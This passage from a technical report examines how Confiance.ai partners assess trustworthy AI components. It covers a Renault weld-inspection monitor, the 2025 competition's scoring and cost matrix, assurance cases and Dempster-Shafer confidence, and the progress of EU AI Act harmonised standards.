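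A 70% target is far from anything an aviation authority would accept, since nearly a third of the boxes could still cut off part of the runway. The method allows a stricter target, but at 99.9% the ranking rule requires at least 3,999 calibration images, and the test set held 2,315. That set also mixed real and synthetic images, so its coverage may not hold in service, where all images are real. Successive frames of one landing also resemble each other, so if the box misses a corner in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. A guarantee per image is therefore of little use for judging a whole approach.

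### A monitor beside the weld classifier

*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023), a paper from Thales and IRT SystemX, starts from the problem of repeated errors. It notes that machine-learning models seldom exceed 99% accuracy, or one wrong answer in a hundred. A single error seldom causes an accident, because engineers design critical systems so that no single failure can. Repeated errors are more dangerous because another part of the system may fail in the meantime.

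The paper proposes an online monitor, a separate component that runs alongside the model. The monitor receives the model's inputs and outputs and, where engineers have installed probes, some of its internal values, then issues a verdict. A controller combines the verdict with the model's answer, using application-specific rules to produce what the paper calls the "safe output". A third element stores the data so engineers can later look for slow drift and adjust the monitor.

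The monitor works on three timescales. Present-time monitoring checks each value against its limits as it arrives. Near-past monitoring examines a recent window and can detect an output that has begun to oscillate. Near-future monitoring extends the current trend to predict whether it will soon cross a limit. For example, if the brightness of successive weld photographs falls from 75 to 70 to 65, and the limit is 60, each photograph is still acceptable but the lamp needs replacing.

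Companies in the programme also agreed on five design principles for monitors:

- Detect every anomaly, with as few false alarms as possible.
- Match the monitor's sophistication to how critical the function is.
- Keep complexity and computing load under control.
- Share no dangerous failure mode with the model.
- Add no unacceptable risk to the system.

The fourth principle constrains the design most. If the monitor were a neural network trained on the same photographs as the classifier, one unusual photograph could make both fail.

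Kaakai and Raffi tried the idea on welds in the rear axles of Renault cars. They treated the classifier as a black box and monitored only its inputs, looking for any unlike those it was trained or specified for, known as out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. With Renault's staff, they chose the two conditions that affected the classifier most, brightness and blur. They altered photographs step by step and set the limits where the classifier's performance fell sharply. Simple rules then raised an alarm for any photograph outside those limits. This procedure yields a usable limit for blur, which Renault's published operational design domain (ODD) lacks.

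LNE, the French national testing laboratory, evaluated the monitor independently on 11,000 images. An alarm counted as correct if the image had medium or heavy noise, and as false if it had slight noise or none. Recall is the share of noisy images that raised an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Type of noise | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 0.68 | 0.90 |
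| Horizontal motion blur | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Too dark | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Too bright | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The monitor caught almost all the badly lit images but missed one in ten with vertical blur. Kaakai and Raffi acknowledge that there were too many false alarms, and the problem could be worse on a production line. Assuming that half the test images had medium or heavy vertical blur, a precision of 0.68 means that the monitor also raised an alarm on about 42% of the others. At that rate, on a line where one photograph in twenty is badly blurred, only about one alarm in ten would be correct, and the operator would have to review nearly half of all photographs. The real share to review is probably lower, because slightly blurred images are likely to cause many of the false alarms and a well-kept line produces few of them.

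Kaakai and Raffi also justify the emphasis on recall by citing the danger of missing a non-compliant weld. But LNE measured recall of noisy photographs, not of defective welds. A recall of 0.99 on dark images shows that the brightness rule works, but not how many defects the classifier and monitor together would let through, which is what a quality manager needs to know.

By February 2023, the teams had tested only present-time monitoring and were still developing monitoring at the other two timescales. The published results therefore cover the part of the design that treats each image separately, but not the detection of persistent failures, the problem that motivated the paper.

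The two rules also miss most unusual inputs. A sharp, well-lit photograph of an oily weld passes both. Engineers can instead use a learned detector, such as a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary weld photographs, and raise an alarm when it rebuilds a new one badly. Such a detector might detect the oil, but it is harder to certify than a brightness threshold and comes closer to breaking the fourth principle. For this reason, the 2025 weld competition included unusual images and scored entrants on how well they recognised them.

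There must also be a fallback. On Renault's line this is easy, because an operator inspects the weld when the component returns UNKNOWN. An aircraft on final approach has no time for an inspection, so the crew or another guidance system must be ready to take over from its landing system within seconds.

### Fitting the component on a processor

All these functions use computing time, and critical products often run on small computers. IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.AI Project* describes trust and deployment on embedded processors as the two conditions the institute worked on. The institute's teams compiled the requirements for size, weight, power consumption, response time, reliability, certification and cost. They found that engineers choose the hardware and software by combining analysis, past experience and, above all, experiment.

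Some models need too much memory to be usable. The standard VGG16 has about 138 million parameters, which occupy about 550 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each. Storing them in 8 bits cuts this to a quarter, and engineers can also remove parameters that contribute little. Either change alters the network slightly, so test results and formal verification for the original do not automatically apply to the smaller version. This is why the programme's W-shaped development cycle includes a second evaluation after implementation.

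A detector's response time and power use depend on the number of calculations it performs. In Zouzou and colleagues' trial, the smaller runway detector, YOLOv5, needs 15.8 billion operations per image and YOLOv6 needs 45.3 billion. At 30 images a second, that is about 470 billion operations a second for YOLOv5 and 1,360 billion for YOLOv6, and the extra operations produce more heat. YOLOv5 also scored slightly higher on the validation images, so YOLOv6 would need some other advantage to justify the extra computation. Its conformal margins were a little narrower, but that is a small advantage.

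Explanations can take longer to compute than the answers. On a desktop graphics card, Elion and colleagues' transformer classified a casting in 25 milliseconds, half the time VGG16 took, but its heat maps took 266 to 291 milliseconds, compared with 89 for a Grad-CAM map for VGG16. A factory that wants a map on the operator's screen for every KO might therefore choose VGG16, although it classifies more slowly. If only engineers need the maps, the transformer is better, and Elion and colleagues suggest making its maps offline. Conformal margins and brightness rules add very little computing time, since the component only adds a stored number or checks a threshold.

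Suppose engineers measure three models on the intended processor (invented numbers):

| Model | Accuracy | Longest response time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 20 ms | 5 W |
| B | 96% | 30 ms | 6 W |
| C | 99% | 60 ms | 15 W |

They can discard B, because A is better in every respect. If the line allows 40 milliseconds per photograph, they must also discard C, unless the company buys a faster processor and accepts its price and power consumption. Each new processor requires new measurements, so the search relies heavily on experiment. IRT Saint Exupéry's account includes no measurements and names no processor, so outsiders cannot tell how much the programme shortened the search.

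Certification narrows the choice further. Graphics processors run networks quickly, but their parallel tasks compete for memory, which makes the longest response time hard to establish. An assessor also needs to know what the software did when it converted the trained model into code for the processor. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical* examines AIDGE, a platform for this conversion designed to avoid dependence on tools that are opaque or outside national control. The paper compares the documents that AIDGE can generate automatically with the requirements of upcoming aviation standards. The analysis is preliminary and suggests possible steps towards certification.

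## Combining the evidence into one judgement

Testing an AI weld inspector produces accuracy figures, robustness results, a calibration error and some measure of how well a monitor spots unusual photographs. Someone must then use these results to decide whether to approve the component. The programme's researchers worked on two ways to reach that decision. One merges the metrics into a single score. The other, the assurance case, keeps the pieces of evidence separate and ties each one to a claim. The 2025 weld competition used a score and published its weights and costs, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

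### How the competition computed its score

IRT SystemX organised the competition, which ran from 17 March to 17 August 2025. Entrants uploaded a component as code. The organisers ran it on several sets of photographs and looked only at the outputs, as *How to build your AI component* explains. For each photograph, the component returned an answer (OK, KO or UNKNOWN) and, optionally, a probability for each answer and an OOD score. An OOD score of 1 or more meant that the photograph lay outside the ODD.

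According to the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, the organisers computed several metrics for each trust attribute, converted each metric to a scale from 0 to 1, and combined the results into one indicator per attribute. For example, they turned a cost into e^(−k × cost), which is 1 at zero cost and falls towards 0 as the cost grows. The final score is a weighted average of six indicators.

| Trust attribute | Weight | What the organisers computed |
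|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 | Cost of the answers, a standard accuracy metric and computing time, on a fifth of the dataset |
| Robustness | 0.25 | The accuracy metric as blur, light, rotation and shift increase |
| OOD monitoring | 0.20 | How well the OOD scores separate normal photographs from unusable ones |
| Uncertainty | 0.15 | Whether the probabilities are calibrated and would lower the cost |
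| Generalisation | 0.05 | Performance on types of weld left out of training |
| Drift | 0.05 | Cost and OOD detection while a sequence of photographs slowly degrades |

Before averaging, the organisers rescaled the indicators against reference solutions. On most attributes, a component that always answers UNKNOWN gets about 10 out of 100, and one with about 3% errors gets about 90. The scale is linear between reference points. Suppose, for illustration, that these two components have raw indicators of 0.3 and 0.8. An entrant who improves from 0.55 to 0.65 then gains 16 points, while one who improves from 0.8 to 0.9 gains only five. The scale therefore compresses differences between components with error rates below 3%, the range where a critical system has to operate.

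### The price of a missed defect

Renault's specification forbids missed defects in one place but calls for minimising them in another. The organisers got round this inconsistency by assigning a cost to each kind of answer.

| | Answer KO | Answer OK | Answer UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld is defective | 26.4 | 3,000 | 41 |
| Weld is good | 30 | 0.4 | 20 |

Let p be the probability that the weld in a given photograph is defective. The expected cost of each answer is then:

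- OK: 3,000p + 0.4(1 − p)
- UNKNOWN: 41p + 20(1 − p)
- KO: 26.4p + 30(1 − p)

OK is cheaper than UNKNOWN when 2,978.6p is less than 19.6, which means p is below about 0.66%. UNKNOWN is cheapest when p is between about 0.66% and about 41%, and KO is cheapest above that.

In the competition's dataset, 500 of 22,851 photographs show a defect, about 2.2%. A component that learned nothing from the image should therefore always answer UNKNOWN, at an average cost of about 20 per photograph. Always answering OK would cost 66, and a perfect component would cost about 1. A component should answer OK only when it estimates that the chance of a defect is at most about a third of the average.

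The matrix also makes one missed defect count as much as 151 unnecessary reviews, because passing a defective weld costs 2,959 more than sending it to the operator, while sending a good weld to the operator costs 19.6 more than passing it. Renault has to decide whether that ratio is right, but it is at least explicit and can be debated. A quality manager who refused to pass any weld with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being defective would have to raise the cost of passing a defective weld from 3,000 to about 196,000.

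The threshold works only if p is accurate. If the component estimates p at 0.5% for a group of welds of which 1% are defective, it will pass them all when it should have sent them for review. An average calibration error of half a percentage point is enough to cause this, though it would look excellent in most reports.

The organisers weighted the three seams by how critical they are, giving c20 and c33 a weight of 0.4 each and c102 a weight of 0.2. The weight appears to multiply every cost for that seam. If so, a miss on c20 counts twice as much in the total as one on c102, but the threshold for answering OK is still 0.66% on both. Entrants would then have a reason to work harder on the more critical seams, but not to be more cautious about answering OK there.

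### How much the costs count

The cost matrix affects less of the score than one might expect. Since 13 June 2025 the organisers' main metric for performance and robustness has been the F1 score, which combines precision (here the share of KO answers that are right) and recall (the share of defects found) with equal weight. We can illustrate this with two invented components and a test set of 100 defective and 4,470 good welds, about a fifth of the dataset.

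| | Missed defects | False alarms | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 5 | 0 | 0.974 | 19,296 |
| Component B | 0 | 5 | 0.976 | 4,576 |

F1 hardly distinguishes them, although A costs four times as much and lets five bad welds through. In the printed formulas, F1 makes up 60% of both the performance and generalisation indicators and all of the robustness indicator, which amounts to 46% of the final score. The cost matrix accounts directly for about 17% of the score, or a little under a third including the uncertainty attribute, which uses the same costs. The organisers adjusted some weights on 13 June, so the printed ones may not all be final.

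Longer computing time also lowers the performance indicator. Using the whole time allowed, a twelfth of a second per photograph, cuts the indicator by about half before rescaling. The organisers measured computing time as the time within which a component processed 95% of photographs. The competition's *FAQ* explains that this was to exclude delays caused by the organisers' own hardware. That is fair to entrants, but one photograph in twenty could take far too long without affecting the score.

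### From 30 to 85

The European Trustworthy AI Association reports that the aggregate score rose from 30 to 85 over a few months, through more than a thousand submissions. Among the organisers' reference solutions, a component with 2.5% to 5% classification errors and 5% errors in OOD detection gets about 90, and one with at most 1% of each gets between 95 and 99. The best entry was therefore a little short of what the organisers call "good". An error rate of 5% on 4,570 test photographs is about 230 mistakes, but this total does not show whether they are all false alarms or include dozens of missed defects.

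Part of the rise may also come from a change of scale. The 13 June changes, which the organisers call minor, replaced the main metric and introduced the rescaling. If the 30 dates from before the changes, it is on a different scale from the 85. The changes came two months into the development phase, although IRT SystemX's *Terms & Conditions* had allowed changes to the formula only until that phase began. A separate clause reserved a general right to modify the rules.

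Another part may come from repeated attempts. Entrants could submit up to five times a day and saw their score each time. When people keep adjusting a component based on its score on the same photographs, some of the improvement is luck that will not carry over to new ones. With roughly 100 defects in a test set, catching one more raises recall by about a percentage point. The organisers re-evaluated each entrant's last submission in a final phase, but the terms don't specify whether they used new photographs, which would have removed most of this doubt.

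### Testing the score itself

On the front page of the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, the organisers list explainability as a criterion, meaning an explanation that helps the operator save time during inspection. Explainability has no weight in the final score, and it could not have been scored because the required outputs were an answer, probabilities and an OOD score, with no field for the location of a defect. An entrant who built a good defect locator would have gained no points for it and lost some for the extra computing time.

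The ODD limits also differed between the specification and the test. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's specification allows a seam to be rotated by up to 10° and requires UNKNOWN beyond that. The organisers tested robustness up to 30° and expected a correct OK or KO throughout. A component that followed the specification and answered UNKNOWN for a photograph tilted by 20° would lose points, about three of the total if the test angles were evenly spaced. The 30° that the railway paper quotes for the programme's weld ODD looks less like a copying error, since the competition's organisers used the same figure. For shifts, the organisers tested only up to 20 pixels, although the specification allows about 100.

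For blur and brightness, they used no numerical limits but kept altering the photographs until a person could no longer see the weld. They confirm in the FAQ that the dataset's blur and brightness values have no connection with the ODD, so the published limits of 60 to 140 "lumens" played no role.

The OOD monitoring score doesn't measure whether a component would raise an alarm when it should. The organisers used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unusable photograph gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen normal one, so only the ranking matters. Suppose a component gives every normal photograph 0.1 and every unusable one 0.4. Its AUROC is perfect, but its scores never reach the alarm threshold of 1, so it would reject nothing on the production line. The organisers acknowledge in the FAQ that the threshold "is not really used" in the evaluation. They also chose test photographs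 that were unambiguous to a human, either clear or barely visible, which leaves out the borderline cases where a monitor is most likely to fail.

The protocol contradicts itself on the weights used in the uncertainty attribute. Because defects are so rare, the organisers measure calibration separately on defective and good welds. The text gives a weight of 0.8 to the error on defective welds and 0.2 to the error on good welds, but the formula reverses them. The indicator is multiplied by 1 minus twice the weighted error. For a component with a calibration error of 0.30 on defects and 0.05 on good welds, that multiplier is 0.5 under the text and 0.8 under the formula. The difference can move the final score by four or five points, enough to reorder a leaderboard. The version in the text makes more sense, given the cost of a missed defect, but only the scoring code would show which one the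 organisers used. The printed formula for the cost saved by using probabilities also appears to be wrong, since it gives a negative result whenever the probabilities help, so the code must differ from it.

Even with every formula corrected, an average lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. A component that scores 100 on five attributes and 0 on uncertainty gets 85, the same total as the competition's best entry. A component that cannot recognise an unusable photograph but scores 100 on everything else gets 80. A component that scores 80 on every attribute also gets 80, though a quality manager would treat these two very differently.

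### Other ways to add up

Two years before the competition, Mattioli and colleagues, the programme's own researchers, warned that a weighted sum assumes the criteria are independent. They called this "a major limitation" because criteria often interact. The weld score's criteria interact because blur and poor light appear in the robustness tests, the synthetic OOD photographs and the drift sequence, so a component that handles bad lighting well may earn points for it three times.

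They suggested the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to every group of criteria as well as to each one alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that robustness and monitoring have a weight of 0.3 each and 1 together. A component that scores 0.9 on robustness and 0.2 on monitoring reaches 0.2 on both, and this shared part gets the full weight of 1. The remaining 0.7 of its robustness score gets a weight of 0.3, so the total is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.41. A component that scores 0.55 on both gets 0.55. A plain average would give both components 0.55, even though the first is much weaker on monitoring.

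The Choquet integral is difficult to use because somebody has to justify each of its weights. It needs 62 of them for six attributes, compared with five free choices for a weighted average. In 2023, Mattioli and colleagues described the aggregation step as work in progress. *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) tries another approach, tropical algebra, which is a kind of arithmetic in which "adding" two numbers means taking the larger or the smaller of them. When the smaller is taken, a good result on one attribute can't compensate for a bad one on another.

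*Introducing RUM* (Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini, November 2025), by researchers from IRT SystemX and the company SafenAI, presents a framework for assessing AI components across their whole life cycle. It has many trust metrics "of non-aggregative nature", which apparently means that they should not be merged into a total. The competition's organisers had a good reason to merge theirs, since they had to rank the entrants and award prizes, which an approving authority doesn't have to do.

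### An argument in place of a total

An assurance case starts from a claim and works down to the evidence for it. The programme drew these arguments as trees, using the Goal Structuring Notation. Jenn (2022), in *Assurance cases*, shows the notation's basic parts: a goal (the claim), a strategy for arguing it, the sub-goals that the strategy requires, and, at the bottom, the solutions (the evidence). Engineers can also attach the context in which a claim holds, such as the ODD.

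Take the claim that the trained model is robust. Engineers can argue it by design, because of the way they trained the model, or by verification, because of what they found when they examined the finished model. For the weld classifier, the tree might look like this:

- Goal: within the ODD, no perturbation smaller than λ changes the model's answer.
  - Strategy: robustness by design
    - The training method limits how fast the outputs can change. Evidence: a mathematical proof.
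    - The engineers' code applies the method correctly. Evidence: a code review and measurements on each layer.
    - The guaranteed distance reaches λ on the required share of test photographs. Evidence: the gap between the scores for OK and KO on each photograph.
  - Strategy: robustness by verification
    - Attacks find no counterexample within λ. Evidence: the test logs.
    - A verifier proves the property on the required share of test photographs. Evidence: its results.
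    - The result still holds on the factory's processor. Evidence: a second round of tests after conversion.

Writing the argument out like this shows a gap between the goal, which covers every photograph in the ODD, and the evidence, which covers only a share of the test photographs. The engineers need another sub-goal, that the test photographs represent the ODD, with evidence from the work on the data. They may also have to weaken the goal. In the competition's score, a robustness indicator of, say, 0.87 would hide the same gap.

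The tree is also a work plan, since its bottom level lists the tests and proofs the engineers must carry out. *Assurance Cases to face the complexity of ML-based systems verification* (Mussot, Jenn and colleagues, 2024) links the argument to the model of the engineering workflow and describes tools that produce verification and validation plans automatically. IRT SystemX had the software company Obeo extend Capella, the modelling tool that already held the end-to-end method, to include the trees. As Obeo's *Modeling Verification & Validation requirements in Capella using Assurance Cases* explains, engineers attach properties such as robustness to the items that pass from one activity to the next. For instance, a trained model would leave training with a stated property that the next activity relies on. The extension then exports the properties and arguments as a text document, the format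 an assessor is likely to want.

Engineers break claims down until the remaining ones are easy to prove or, in Obeo's words, "consensually deemed true". Consensus among people who want a product approved is poor evidence. A tree can also be well organised and still omit an important sub-goal, such as a claim about oil on the metal. Software can't fix either problem. Everything in the robustness tree above depends on λ, but nothing in the tree ensures that the changes that occur on the line are small pixel changes.

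### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A tree shows how the parts of an argument connect but not how much confidence the argument deserves. This matters most at the start of a project, when the engineers have a template with several possible strategies and no results. In *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning*, Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues (2024) proposed adding numerical values to the template to help a product owner choose a strategy, and demonstrated this on the robustness of machine-learning models.

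Dempster-Shafer theory is one established way to produce such figures. It divides a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty, whereas ordinary probability divides it only between true and false. Belief is the part that the evidence commits to the claim being true, disbelief is the part it commits to the claim being false, and uncertainty is the part it doesn't commit either way. An expert who has seen a training method succeed in half of its trials could assign 0.5 to belief and 0.5 to disbelief, while one who has never come across the method would assign the full 1 to uncertainty. A single probability might be 50% in both cases, which wouldn't show that the second expert should find out more.

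Suppose experts rate three ways of making a model robust by design: Lipschitz training; certified training, which uses a verifier's bounds; and randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Method | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz training | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
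| Certified training | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

Disbelief is almost the same in all three rows. The experts are less sure about randomised smoothing, but they do not think it is likely to fail. Its belief is 15 points lower than that of Lipschitz training, and 14 of those points are uncertainty. If all the open questions were resolved in each method's favour, the beliefs would be 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97, so a project with time to spare could reasonably study randomised smoothing further before rejecting it. A project that has to choose now would take Lipschitz training, but its lead over certified training is only five points, and the order would flip if the experts moved 0.06 of their belief in Lipschitz training to uncertainty.

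Figures like these depend entirely on the experts' inputs. They do not measure how often models trained in these ways are robust, and they do not account for any accuracy lost through such training. An earlier paper, *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), applied a related method to a rehabilitation robot, using a graph of 65 nodes, and concluded that the result was "completely dependent" on the confidence values that people put in.

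Under the simplest rule for passing figures up the tree, which treats claims as independent, the belief in a goal that needs several sub-goals is the product of their beliefs. Ten sub-goals, each with a belief of 0.90 and a disbelief of 0.02, give the goal a belief of 0.35, a disbelief of 0.18 and an uncertainty of 0.47. A team that divides its argument more finely will get a lower belief in the goal, unless its experts raise their belief in the smaller claims to match. This makes figures from trees of different sizes hard to compare.

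*Safe AI* (2022) warns that both Dempster-Shafer methods and methods based on Bayesian networks can give implausible results in assurance cases. In a standard type of example, two experts explain why a classifier fails. One assigns a belief of 0.99 to the lighting and 0.01 to the labels, and the other assigns 0.99 to the lens and 0.01 to the labels. Dempster's rule for merging evidence keeps only the combinations on which the experts agree and rescales them to sum to 1. They agree only on the labels, so the rule assigns 1 to the labels, a cause both experts considered almost impossible. Milder disagreement distorts the result less, and the rule is unnecessary when one group of experts fills in the tree together.

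Practitioners seem unconvinced by such numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which covers arguments about the most advanced general-purpose models, cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Dempster-Shafer theory as a way of gaining confidence. The paper finds significant doubt that anyone can obtain a reliable absolute probability for a whole case.

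### What an auditor could use

Of the two forms, only the assurance case could be used by an auditor, who has to find out why somebody thinks a component is safe and then check the reasons. With a tree, the auditor can reject one piece of evidence, such as a set of attacks that were too weak, and see which claims lose support. With a score of 85, the auditor could only reject the whole number, and would then have to argue about whether monitoring deserved a weight of 0.20.

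The score is useful earlier, when engineers have several candidate components and want to discard most of them. Its separate measurements, such as the recall on defective welds, the accuracy at each level of darkness and the ranking of OOD photographs, can also each support a claim in an assurance case, provided that the engineers report them before anyone applies the weights. The assurance case would then state Renault's cost of 3,000 for a missed defect as an assumption, next to the claim that depends on it.

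A middle course is to judge each area separately, without adding up the results. The reliability part of the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a German catalogue for assessing AI, has four risk areas: errors on regular inputs, robustness to corrupted or manipulated inputs, catching inputs outside the component's domain, and unrealistic or missing uncertainty estimates. These are close to the four most heavily weighted attributes in the weld competition. An assessor who judged them separately would notice a component that gave no uncertainty estimates, however well it did in the other three areas.

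Dempster-Shafer figures are better suited to engineers choosing a method than to auditors. Idmessaoud and colleagues designed their assessment for that choice, and test results should have replaced most of the experts' guesses by the time of an audit. If a claim still has a large uncertainty, the auditor can examine that claim first without relying on the exact figure.

Building a good tree still depends heavily on the people who do it. *Safety arguments and confidence quantification*, a page from LAAS-CNRS, a French public laboratory that works on these methods, notes that there is no systematic way to build a safety case, or to demonstrate confidence in it, for systems such as autonomous vehicles that have many uncertainties and no standard covering them.

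## How the work fed into European standards

An auditor can search an assurance case for gaps, but needs an agreed rule to decide how much evidence is enough. In regulated industries, that rule usually comes from a standard. The Grand Challenge therefore funded work on standards as well as engineering, and the Confiance.ai partners hoped their methods would help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

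### How a harmonised standard works

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk AI systems in general terms. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness without giving a test or a threshold. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. If a company follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the articles the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A company may instead prove compliance in its own way, but then it has to justify its method as well as the result.

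A text becomes a harmonised standard in five steps:

1. The European Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies whose members are national bodies such as AFNOR in France and DIN in Germany.
2. A joint committee of the two, JTC 21, writes a draft or adopts an international standard. The Danish standards body provides its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*.
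3. The national bodies comment on the draft and vote on it in a public enquiry. Approval takes both enough countries and enough of the population they represent.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. As European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the presumption of conformity starts only then.

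The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, JTC 21 missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures the two bodies took in response. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry could skip the usual final vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

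EN 18286, on quality management, was the only one. It failed its enquiry in January 2026 on both the number of countries and the share of population, and drew 1,288 comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce for JTC 21. The committee revised it, CEN and CENELEC had published it by July, and the Commission cited it in October. The table shows the status of the main texts that month, with "pr" marking drafts.

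| Subject | Document | Article of the Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | In development |
| Datasets and bias | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 | 10 | In development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 | In development |
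| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | 15 | In development |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | 15 | In development, as a separate project since August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | In development |

Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only. That article covers how a company organises its work, so makers of AI systems can now show that their procedures are in order, but they have no harmonised standard for showing that a system is accurate or robust.

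The missing standards are one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in products that other EU laws already regulate.

The Act will affect most of the companies behind Confiance.ai less directly than one might expect from these dates. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act applies in full to some regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, but only in a limited way to motor vehicles, civil aviation and railways, where AI requirements are to be introduced through each sector's own legislation. Systems built only for military use are outside the Act. Airbus, Safran, Renault, Valeo, Thales and Naval Group sell mainly into these sectors. JTC 21's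 standards may reach them later through sector rules, but the aviation standard discussed below matters more to an aircraft maker.

### AFNOR's mandate and its roadmap

AFNOR was responsible for the standards pillar of the Grand Challenge, with a mandate to create the "normative environment of trust" for certifying critical systems that use AI. According to ActuIA, the state committed €1.2 million, equivalent to less than 3% of Confiance.ai's €45 million budget. Drafting standards costs far less than building software because companies pay their own experts to attend committee meetings. The money went towards a platform for cooperation between French organisations, work within the standards committees, and links with other countries.

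In the summer of 2021, AFNOR consulted 260 French organisations working on AI and then drew up a roadmap. One of its starting points was that many French companies, especially start-ups and small firms, did not see why standards mattered to them. The roadmap has six axes, and the last column of the table gives the closest standard or measure that existed by late 2026.

| Axis | What AFNOR wanted | Closest result by late 2026 |
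|---|---|---|
| Trust | Definitions, requirements, metrics and controls for security, safety, explainability, robustness, transparency and fairness | JTC 21 drafts on most of these, and an ISO/IEC specification on explainability |
| Governance and management | Quality and risk management systems for AI | ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 and a draft on risk |
| Oversight and reporting | People able to take over when a system leaves its normal range, and fast reporting of major incidents | Drafts on human oversight and on incident data |
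| Certification bodies | Trained staff, methods and tools for assessing AI systems | ISO/IEC 42006, on auditing AI management systems |
| Digital tools | Rules for qualifying simulations and making them work together | No specific text among the main standards and drafts |
| Access | Standards that are easier to find and use | A Commission proposal on public access to standards |

The results in the last column come mostly from *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards body. The committees went on to work on the subjects AFNOR picked, but this does not show that AFNOR influenced them, because any reader of the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have listed much the same subjects.

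Two of the matches are also loose. ISO/IEC 42006 covers bodies that audit a company's management system, whereas AFNOR wanted certifiers able to assess the AI systems themselves. AFNOR also thought ISO's management standard, 42001, might become a harmonised European standard. JTC 21 has been adopting it as a European standard, but not for use under the Act. The committee wrote EN 18286 for that purpose because the Act needs a standard focused on health, safety and fundamental rights.

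The gap on simulation matters most for the Grand Challenge. Chiaroni and the PRISSMA partners had both asked when simulation counts as evidence, and AFNOR put the question on the roadmap. Five years later, the main lists of AI standards still include none devoted to it.

### Standards that shaped the programme

The best-documented influence was that of standards on the programme. Awadid and colleagues took the overall structure of the end-to-end method from drafts of two standards and expected the method to be consistent with them "by construction".

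ISO/IEC 5338 describes the processes in the life cycle of an AI system. It extends the older standards for systems engineering (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288) and software (12207), which engineers in large companies already use. This helps to explain why the programme's method reads like ordinary systems engineering with extra steps for data and models. ISO published 5338 in December 2023. The partners had worked from a draft, so their promise that the method is consistent with the standard applies to that draft. Someone would have to compare the method with the final version to confirm that it is still consistent.

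SAE AS6983 is a process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. The G-34 group of SAE, an American engineering society, is writing it with the WG-114 group of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, which numbers it ED-324. Thales still listed it among "incoming" standards in its January 2026 white paper. Confiance.ai based its method partly on this standard, which was still unpublished more than a year after the programme ended, so aviation authorities cannot yet ask companies to follow it.

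The partners also took their definition of trustworthiness from a draft international standard, and the Capella model of the method takes terms such as "stakeholder", "concern" and "viewpoint" from a draft standard on describing architectures. This was sensible for the programme's members, because a company that adopts the method should have less to change when its customers or regulators require the standards.

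### People on the committees

Members of the Grand Challenge also serve in the groups that write the standards. Thales says it co-chairs WG-114 with Airbus, so two founding members of Confiance.ai lead the European half of the aviation work. The CEA, another founding member, sits on ISO and CEN-CENELEC committees, according to Terrier, and has taken part in Adra-e, a European project that monitors AI standards and makes recommendations on them.

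The clearest link in JTC 21 is Patrick Bezombes, who chaired the French standardisation committee when AFNOR presented its roadmap. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page for the accuracy draft, lists him as a convenor, or working group leader, alongside Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug from Germany and Enrico Panai, also from France. French engineers had worked hardest on accuracy and robustness. But Bezombes's link is with the standards pillar, and his role as convenor does not show that Confiance.ai's methods reached the draft.

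A position in a committee gives limited power. Convenors decide how to run the discussion and help settle the wording, and are supposed to put national and company interests aside. National bodies then vote on the result, and they sometimes reject it, as in the failed enquiry on EN 18286, even when the committee is far behind schedule and everyone involved wants a standard.

### Ideas and text

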